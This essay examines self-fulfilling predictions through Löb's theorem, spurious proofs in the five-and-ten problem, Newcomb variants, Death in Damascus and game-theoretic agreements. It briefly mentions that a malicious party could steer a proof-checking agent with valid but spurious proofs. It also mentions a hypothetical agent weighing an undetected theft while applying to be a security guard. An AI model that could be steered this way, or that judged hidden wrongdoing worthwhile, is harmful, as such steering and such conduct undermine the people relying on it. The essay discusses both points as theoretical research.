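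The reasoner must itself believe the premise. If the doctor knows that believing in the cure would make it work but never tells the patient, line 5 is missing and the derivation stops. So an observer can't use the theorem to infer a prediction just because it would be accurate if believed.

The doctor could instead have said that the cure will fail if the patient believes it will fail, which is just as true of a self-fulfilling cure. A reflexive patient who heard only this would become convinced, by the same nine steps, that the cure will fail. His belief depends on which of the two true statements the doctor made, and the proof gives him no reason to prefer one belief to the other.

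If he accepts both statements, he will believe that the cure will work and that it won't. A reasoner of this kind who believes a contradiction will believe everything. So if he is consistent, he cannot accept both statements, even when both are true.

This limits how far the theorem applies to people like Velleman's Tamsin, who recognises that she would be right whether she believed she would stay up or go to bed. A consistent reasoner of Löb's kind could be in her position, and other people could know it, but the reasoner could not establish both facts about itself.

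### Does human belief work like proof?

The derivation works for any statement C for which the reasoner accepts BC → C, even if believing C has no effect on whether it is true. Suppose Ann trusts her eyesight, and so thinks that if she comes to believe there is a parcel on her doorstep, there is one. If she were a reflexive reasoner of type 4, she would have to conclude that there is a parcel without going to look. She also thinks that if she comes to believe there is no parcel, there is none, so she would have to conclude that there is no parcel as well.

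People often trust beliefs they have not yet formed without ending up believing everything as a result, so they can't be reasoners of this kind.

Such a reasoner can't even believe in his own consistency without being inconsistent. To believe that you will never believe a contradiction is to believe "if I believe a contradiction, it is true", since no contradiction is true. By Löb's theorem, a reflexive reasoner who accepts this believes a contradiction. Kurt Gödel proved the corresponding result for arithmetic, which cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Smullyan adds that if the reasoner is consistent and never wrongly thinks that he believes something, he can't conclude that he is inconsistent either, so he remains undecided forever.

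People don't meet Smullyan's conditions for a reasoner. He admits that believing every tautology would take something like immortality. People also overlook their own beliefs and change their minds, whereas Bp is true if the reasoner ever believes p.

I think the most important difference between people and formal systems is that people get beliefs by looking, while a formal system's axioms and rules settle what it can prove. Ann's belief about the parcel is supposed to depend on what is on the doorstep. Löb's theorem doesn't apply to the conditional she actually trusts, which is "if I look and see a parcel, there is one".

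People can also refuse to accept the statement about their own beliefs. Smullyan considers a native who tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight", and advises the visitor to stop believing the rules of the island. He points out that a mathematical system does not have this option. The theorem is therefore a more serious problem for a computer program that acts on what it can prove.

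### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a program that must take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own code and that of its surroundings, which pay it the value of the bill it takes.

The program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. If it finds no such proof after a long search, it takes the ten. This seems safe because the ten pays more.

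Let P be the statement "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0". The program can reason as follows.

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then I will find a proof, if I search for long enough, and take the five.
3. I will get $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. I will not take the ten, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.

Line 4 relies on how logicians use "if". They count "if A then B" as false only when A is true and B is false, so if A is false, the conditional is true, however absurd. They call such a conditional vacuously true.

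Since the program can prove line 5, Löb's theorem implies that it can prove P. It finds the proof and takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it contains no logical mistake.

P is self-fulfilling. A version of the program with too little time to find the proof would take the ten and receive $10, so P would be false of that version. P therefore fails MacKay's test, yet a program that searches long enough is certain to prove it and ends up with $5 less as a result.

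The program misuses P. A good choice depends on what the program would get if it took the ten. The second half of P is true only because the program takes the five, so it doesn't show what taking the ten would yield.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example is lopsided, since the program takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten by default. A program that looked for the shortest proofs about both bills and then took the better bill would take the ten, because it is easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But in a more complicated environment, the proof of what each bill really pays would be longer, while the spurious proof could stay short.

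Someone who supplies the proofs can also exploit the problem. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Vladimir Slepnev, 2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a theory of how agents should choose.) Slepnev's program receives a proof that some act is best, checks it, and performs the act if the proof is valid. A malicious supplier can control the program by giving it a valid but spurious proof, without telling it anything false.

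In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein traces the problem to comparing acts. A program that takes any bill it can prove will bring at least $7 is safe because it relies only on a conditional about the bill it takes, and that conditional isn't vacuous. A program that takes the ten unless it can prove that the five pays more is not safe, because it also relies on a conditional about the bill it leaves.

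### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy, which *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes and analyses. Before comparing payoffs, the program checks whether it can prove that it will not take a particular bill. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that bill. People who work on these programs call this "playing chicken with the universe".

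Without the rule, a proof of the prediction "I will not take the ten" can make it come true. The program can use the proof to show that the ten would pay nothing, and then leave the ten because it seems worthless. With the rule, a proof of the prediction makes the program take the ten, so the prediction is false. The rule makes "I will not take the five" self-defeating in the same way, so the program is contrapredictive, but only towards predictions it proves itself.

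As long as the program's logic proves only truths, it will never find either proof, so it never has to act against one. It then compares the payoffs, using conditionals that are reliable. It can prove that if it takes the ten, it gets $10. If it could also prove that taking the ten gets it nothing, the two results would together prove that it won't take the ten. No such proof exists, so the program takes the ten.

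An outside observer who assumes that the program's logic is free of error can prove in advance what the program will choose. The program cannot make the same assumption about its own logic, because by Löb's theorem it would then be able to prove anything. Its choice is fully determined, but it cannot prove what that choice will be. MacKay put Ann in a similar position, though the program's position results partly from a rule that a programmer could delete.

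Benson-Tilsen also asked whether an idealised program could do without the rule. Such a program can find out whether any given statement is provable, which no real computer can always do. For each act, it tests the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first for which it can prove "if I perform this act, I get this payoff". If it could prove that it won't perform an act, every such conditional about that act would be provable, so it would record whichever payoff came first.

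The order in which the program tests payoffs therefore affects its choice. It takes the five if it tests $5 first for the five and $0 first for the ten, but it takes the ten if it tests the highest possible payoff first for both. Benson-Tilsen proved that starting with the highest payoff for every act is the only order that guarantees the best choice whatever the true payoffs are. This order has the same effect as Nesov's rule, because a proof that the program won't perform an act would make that act look as attractive as possible.

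### Where the remedy falls short

Benson-Tilsen is not satisfied with the rule because the program seems to deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether the program would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code.

The rule is hard to extend to programs that reason with probabilities. In the obvious version, the program performs any act to which it gives a probability of zero. In one framework that Benson-Tilsen discusses, this may only raise the probability from zero to an infinitely small value.

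Making the program less certain doesn't solve the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if it is 95% sure it faces the choice between five and ten, it can still go through the whole argument on the assumption that it does. Uncertainty about its hardware can lead to other mistakes. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It may keep going left because it expects that if it went right, it would be insane and disaster would follow.

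A more promising approach is for the agent to try each act occasionally and see what happens. This works only if the agent cannot predict when it will experiment. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule similar to Nesov's: if the agent is too sure of what it will do, it does something else. An agent that faces similar choices often enough can then learn what each act leads to.

But an act can have different results as a rare experiment than as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. A single random theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer cannot foresee it or may not think it worth punishing. If the agent concludes that stealing is worthwhile and makes it a policy, the interviewer will see this in the code and won't hire it.

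*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same failure in logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. If a trader with enough money bets that an act would turn out badly, the agent avoids the act. The bet is then never tested, so the trader loses no money and can make the same bet again.

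A proof can also mislead an agent that can't prove what it won't do. *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives an example with two options. Option 1 pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while option 2 always pays 5. The agent takes option 1 only if it can prove in arithmetic that doing so pays 10.

If the agent took option 1, arithmetic would prove both that it did and that the option paid 10, and so would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's result, arithmetic would then be inconsistent and the payoff would be 0. The agent can therefore prove "if I take option 1, I get 0". Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the agent takes option 2 and gets 5, although option 1 would have paid 10. Nesov's rule does not apply here, because the agent cannot prove that it won't take option 1.

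People don't have this trouble with the two bills. Demski and Garrabrant imagine asking someone who is certain to take the ten what would happen if they took the five. The person might give an absurd answer, such as that they would have to be blind, but would still see that the five is worth less. Demski and Garrabrant think human decision-making does something here that nobody yet understands well enough to program.

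## How should someone choose when their choice has been predicted?

Whether or not Ann has to believe a prediction about herself, she still has to decide what to do. She can learn from an accurate prediction what she will do, but not whether it is a good idea. Decision theorists disagree about how much the prediction should influence her choice.

### Boxes that reveal the prediction

Philosophers usually discuss this question through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. Ann can take either a large box alone or both the large box and a small one that contains $1,000. She can't see into the large box. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in it if he predicted she would take only that box, and has left it empty if he predicted she would take both.

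In another version the large box is transparent, so Ann learns the prediction before she chooses. Seeing a full box is like being handed a slip that says "You will take one box", and seeing an empty one is like being handed a slip that says "You will take two". *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* lists the four policies she could follow. The last column of the table adds which predictions would come true under each policy.

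| Policy | If the large box is full | If it is empty | Accurate predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-boxer | takes one | takes one | "one" |
| two-boxer | takes two | takes two | "two" |
| conformist | takes one | takes two | "one" and "two" |
| rebel | takes two | takes one | none |

The rebel is contrapredictive, and the conformist resembles the Ann who goes along with any slip she believes. But the conformist responds to money she can see, so her choice doesn't depend on believing the prediction. If the large box is full, she takes it alone even if she thinks the predictor is a fraud. The prediction therefore binds her by MacKay's test, although the opposite prediction would have bound her too.

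The rebel makes the story inconsistent. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) that every prediction about her would be wrong, so the predictor could not be reliable. In 2010 the philosopher C. J. G. Meacham dealt with this by excluding such agents from the problem. MacDermott and colleagues prefer a solution they credit to Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006). In this version, the predictor considers only what Ann would do if she saw the large box full, and fills it if she would then take just that box.

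The predictor can now be right about a rebel. He correctly predicts that she would take both boxes if the large one were full, so he leaves it empty. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. With a conformist, he has to fill the large box, so he no longer has a choice of accurate predictions. This works because he predicts Ann's policy instead of her act. Her act depends on what he puts in the box, but her policy doesn't, so he can be right about any policy without looking for a fixed point.

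### Choosing in front of a full box

Suppose Ann sees $1,000,000 in the large box. Three well-known theories give her different reasons for choosing, and they don't all lead to the same choice.

Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. Taking both boxes gets Ann $1,001,000 and taking one gets her $1,000,000. Nothing she does now can empty the large box, so she should take both.

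Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. When the large box is opaque, taking it alone is good news, because people who do so usually find it full. When Ann can see the money, her choice gives her no news about it, so the theory recommends taking both boxes.

Functional decision theory recommends choosing as if Ann were settling what her decision procedure does wherever it runs, including in the predictor's model of her. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, conclude that she should take one box. If her procedure takes one box when the large box is full, the predictor will probably fill it, and she can expect

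0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

The second term covers the rare case where he wrongly leaves the box empty and she takes both. If her procedure takes both boxes from a full display, she can expect

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

She makes this comparison even while looking at the money. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory updateless if it compares policies this way, without taking account of what the agent has just seen. They show that this feature explains the advice to take one box. Updateless versions of the causal and evidential theories also recommend taking one box, whereas a version of functional decision theory that takes account of the full box recommends taking both.

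The accuracy of the prediction doesn't settle this dispute, because defenders of all three theories can agree that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that most people who see a full box will leave the small one behind. A causal theorist thinks those people are making a mistake. A functional theorist thinks they are right because people with this policy usually find the box full, not because someone predicted their choice.

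The dispute nearly disappears if Ann can commit herself before the predictor studies her. MacDermott and colleagues note that causal and evidential theorists would then both commit to taking only one box even if they see that both are full, because this raises their expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. But *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out that an evidential theorist would need to understand the situation and have a chance to commit before seeing what is in the boxes.

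In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) calls people insane if they can see what is in both boxes and still leave the small one behind. He accepts that they end up richer, and that everyone can foresee this, but he doesn't think it makes them more rational. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge a theory by how well its followers tend to do. Which theory does best by this standard depends on which predictors people are likely to meet, since a predictor that paid $1,000,000 only to people who take both boxes would make those people rich.

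### True predictions that make bad advice

Arntzenius also describes predictions that make evidential theorists poorer. Mary bets repeatedly on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it.

Whether she hears that she will win or lose her bet, backing the Red Sox seems better, because a win would pay $2 instead of $1 and a loss would cost $1 instead of $2. As an evidential theorist, she therefore always backs the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. If she ignored the announcements and backed the Yankees, she would gain an average of 70 cents a game.

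These predictions are self-fulfilling. Suppose the Yankees are about to win and Mary hears that she will lose her bet. If she believes it, she backs the Red Sox and loses. If she dismisses it, she backs the Yankees and wins, so her disbelief would be correct and she would be $2 better off than if she had believed the prediction.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which the prediction is part of an attempt at blackmail. Ann has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who knows whether the rumour is true writes to her, asking for $1,000. His letter says that either she has no termites and will pay him, or she has termites and won't. He works out how she would respond, and sends the letter only if this statement is true.

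An evidential theorist pays, because paying would be proof that she has no termites. Causal and functional theorists refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. Refusing seems right, because someone known to pay gets such letters only when her house is sound, so she loses $1,000 each time without making her house any safer.

### An appointment in Damascus

Arntzenius assumes that a causal theorist who bets on the baseball has no opinion about which team he will back. Suppose instead that he expects to back the Yankees. If he then hears that he will lose, he can infer that the Red Sox will win, and he will want to switch. But if he expects to switch, the same announcement implies that the Yankees will win.

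Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the best-known problem of this kind into decision theory in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or travel to Aleppo, and he will survive if Death is in the other city. But Death has already predicted where he will be, and Death's predictions are extremely reliable. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose they are perfect. Suppose also that escaping death is worth 10 to the man and the journey to Aleppo is worth −1.

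In the Death in Damascus case, nobody tells the man what Death has predicted, but he can infer it by predicting his own choice. If he expects to go to Aleppo, he expects Death to be there and would rather stay in Damascus, and if he expects to stay, he would rather go for the same reason. He is contrapredictive towards his own predictions, even though he only wants to live and not to defy anyone.

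Let a be his credence, or degree of belief, that he will go to Aleppo. It is also his credence that Death will be there. A causal theorist treats Death's location as something the man's choice cannot change, so the two cities are worth

Aleppo: 10(1 − a) − 1 = 9 − 10a

Damascus: 10a.

If a is below 0.45, Aleppo is better, and if a is above 0.45, Damascus is better. At exactly 0.45, both are worth 4.5.

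Evidential and functional theorists have the simpler view that the man should stay where he is. Death will have predicted his choice either way, so going to Aleppo is worth −1, because of the journey, and staying is worth 0.

### Deliberating until the credence stops changing

If the man becomes certain that he will make whichever choice currently looks better, he will change his mind endlessly. In a 1990 book on the dynamics of deliberation, the philosopher Brian Skyrms modeled people as changing their credences gradually. A person becomes somewhat more confident that they will perform the acts that look better than average, works out what this implies about the situation, and compares the acts again.

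Suppose the man begins 20% confident that he will go to Aleppo. Aleppo is then worth 7 and Damascus 2, so he leans further towards Aleppo. If each round of thought raises his credence by 2 percentage points for every point of difference in value, it rises to 30%, then 36%, then 39.6%, and eventually settles at 45%. If he reacted much more strongly to the difference, he might swing back and forth without settling, but 45% would still be the credence at which he had no reason to change.

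Arntzenius calls such a state a deliberational equilibrium, and argues that a rational person's deliberation must end in one. He bases this on a maxim he takes from the singer Edith Piaf, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. If the man firmly decides to go to Aleppo, he will expect to find Death there, and so can foresee regretting his decision.

The problem can arise even when prediction is imperfect. In an example that Arntzenius takes from the philosopher Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing has an expected value of 8.9. But he thinks 90% of the people who would press it are psychopaths, so once he is sure he will press it, the expected value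 falls to −89. The two acts are equally good when he is about 10% confident that he will press the button.

An equilibrium exists under fairly mild conditions. If there are finitely many acts and situations, the possible credences form a convex and compact set, so any continuous rule for revising them has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. The theorem doesn't cover a predictor who pays a large sum to anyone who ends up undecided and nothing to anyone who ends up certain, because the payment is discontinuous. Arntzenius thinks we can ignore such predictors because the laws of physics are probably continuous, and no physical system obeying continuous laws could behave this way.

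A decision may also have several equilibria. Suppose that a benefactor, instead of Death, waits in the predicted city with a gift worth 10. The man is in equilibrium if he is certain of staying in Damascus, which is then worth 10, or certain of going to Aleppo, which is then worth 9. He is also in equilibrium if he is 55% confident that he will go to Aleppo, because each city is then worth 4.5. If he starts at 60%, deliberating will make him certain of going to Aleppo.

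Arntzenius adds that an ideally rational person is always in an equilibrium with the highest utility, which here means staying in Damascus. This selects a belief for its benefits rather than for the evidence supporting it. That was a poor reason for Bob to believe that his jump would succeed, but the man can decide to stay in Damascus, and that decision gives him good evidence about where he will be.

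Evidential theorists can get stuck in a much worse equilibrium. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a choice between $1 and $100, with a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make the agent do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done and leave her needing a $1,000 medical check. An evidential theorist who expects to take the $1 will reason that she would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had struck her, which would leave her $900 worse off. So she takes the $1, as she expected. If she had expected to take the $100, she would have taken it. Causal and functional theorists take the $100 whatever they expect, because taking it doesn't cause a cosmic ray to strike.

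The philosopher James Joyce agrees that the man in Damascus should deliberate until his credences settle, but for a different reason. The man's inclination to go to Aleppo is evidence about where Death will be, and he should consider all his evidence before he compares the cities. Once he reaches 45%, he may go to either. He will regret his choice as soon as he makes it, but Joyce denies that foreseeable regret makes a choice irrational.

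### When neither act is better

At 45%, the man has no reason to prefer either city, so he also has no reason to act in a way that makes 45% accurate. Suppose he knows that he always stays where he is when two options seem equally good. He then has evidence that he will stay in Damascus, so his credence in going to Aleppo should fall, and Aleppo looks better again.

Arntzenius accepts that his theory doesn't recommend an act. He thinks decision theory evaluates only the credences people should have in their acts at the end of deliberation, which he admits is "odd, to say the least". The theory is therefore little help to someone deciding which city to go to.

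It might seem better to say that the man should go to Aleppo with a probability of 45%. Arntzenius replies that people rarely have a device that could make such a choice for them, and that having one would change the problem. The numbers support him. If the man tosses a fair coin that Death can't predict, he can expect 4.5 wherever Death goes:

Death in Damascus: ½ × 0 + ½ × 9 = 4.5

Death in Aleppo: ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1) = 4.5.

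Without the coin, Death is always waiting for the man, so he gets 0 if he stays and −1 if he goes. At equilibrium he values both cities at 4.5, but he calculates that value as if Death's location were independent of his choice, so it does not predict how well he will do.

Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that, in many of these cases, solutions like Arntzenius's depend on calculating expected utility incorrectly. He tentatively defends Joyce's approach instead.

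Joyce's approach handles part of the difficulty better. If both cities are equally good, the man can pick one without a reason to prefer it. But this doesn't explain why his evidence should support a credence of 45%. If he knows how he breaks ties, his evidence may support some other figure. Deliberation gives him no reason to revise the equilibrium credence, but that isn't evidence that the credence is accurate.

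### A prediction announced to every player

In a game, what each player should do depends on what the others will do, so announcing a prediction about all of them may change what each one wants to do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. If someone predicts such a combination publicly and everyone believes it, no player has a reason to make the prediction false.

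In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they believe an announcement that both will cooperate, each has a reason to defect. The only announcement that would still come true if they believed it is that both will defect.

This assumes that the players reason as causal theorists. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a version in which the two players have identical source code. Evidential theorists cooperate because cooperating is evidence that the twin will too. But if they were already certain that the twin would cooperate, they would learn nothing more by cooperating, so they would defect. An announcement that both will cooperate would therefore be self-defeating. The same announcement would be accurate for functional theorists, who would each choose as if choosing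 for both. So whether a prediction stays accurate once announced depends partly on the players' decision theory.

Some games have an equilibrium only if the players choose at random. Suppose Death can't predict the man in Damascus and has to guess where to meet him. In equilibrium, Death goes to Aleppo with a probability of 45%, which makes both cities equally good for the man. The man goes there with a probability of 50%, which makes both equally good for Death. If someone announces these probabilities, neither gains or loses by departing from them, so, as before, the announcement gives them no reason to choose with exactly those probabilities.

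Skyrms showed that players can reach a Nash equilibrium by deliberating, and Arntzenius summarises the conditions. All the players must begin with the same credences about what everyone will do, treat one another's choices as independent, and know how everyone else revises their credences. Under these conditions, the deliberational equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria. Arntzenius acknowledges that these assumptions are strong. If a game has several equilibria, the players coordinate on one only because they started with the same credences.

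### Aumann's agreement

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that even if players talk before a game and agree on the equilibrium they like best, their agreement may achieve nothing. In his example, two players, Ann and Ben, each choose between a risky option and a safe one. Each cell gives Ann's payoff first and Ben's second.

| | Ben takes the risk | Ben plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes the risk | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
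| Ann plays safe | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The game has a Nash equilibrium in which both players take the risk and another in which both play safe. An announcement of either would come true if they both believed it. Both prefer the first, but Ann should take the risk only if she thinks the probability that Ben will take it is more than 7/8. If that probability is p, her expected payoff is 9p from taking the risk and 7 + p from playing safe.

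Suppose they agree to take the risk, and then go to separate rooms to choose. Ann wonders whether the agreement should make her more confident that Ben will take it. Whatever Ben plans to do, he wants her to take the risk, because he will get 9 instead of 0 if he takes it too, and 8 instead of 7 if he plays safe. So he would have made the agreement either way. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

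If Ann was only 80% confident beforehand, the agreement gives her no reason to change her mind. Taking the risk is worth 7.2 to her and playing safe is worth 7.8, so she plays safe. If Ben reasons the same way, they break an agreement both would have been glad to keep.

Game theorists call a promise self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if he meant to keep it. Ben's promise is self-committing but not self-signalling. Being self-committing resembles being accurate if believed, and being self-signalling would make the promise evidence that Ben means to keep it. Aumann's example therefore shows, for two players, that a prediction can be accurate if believed without giving anyone a reason to believe it.

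A small change to the payoffs would make the promise informative. If a player who played safe always got 7, Ben would gain nothing by misleading Ann when he meant to play safe. He might as well be honest, so his promise would be some evidence that he meant to take the risk.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic in 1996, but suspected that talking would help people reach the better outcome anyway. Charness tested this in experiments where one player sent the other a message. Messages were effective when the sender chose them before choosing an action, but much less so when the sender had already chosen an action, even though the payoffs gave the sender the same motive to mislead in both cases. People may treat an early message as a sincere statement of intent, and a later one as an attempt to influence them.

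*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, by Clark, Kay and Sefton, compared games with different payoffs. Communication moved players towards the better equilibrium, but agreements were fragile when the payoffs made players strictly prefer that the other person make a particular choice, as in Aumann's game. These results support Aumann's account of what makes an agreement weak, while Charness's results show that people sometimes trust one another more than Aumann argued they should.

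A neutral forecaster who announced that both players would take the risk would not have Ben's motive to mislead. But even if Ann trusted the forecaster's honesty, she would have to be more than 87.5% sure that Ben would act on the forecast before taking the risk, and Ben would have to be equally sure of her.
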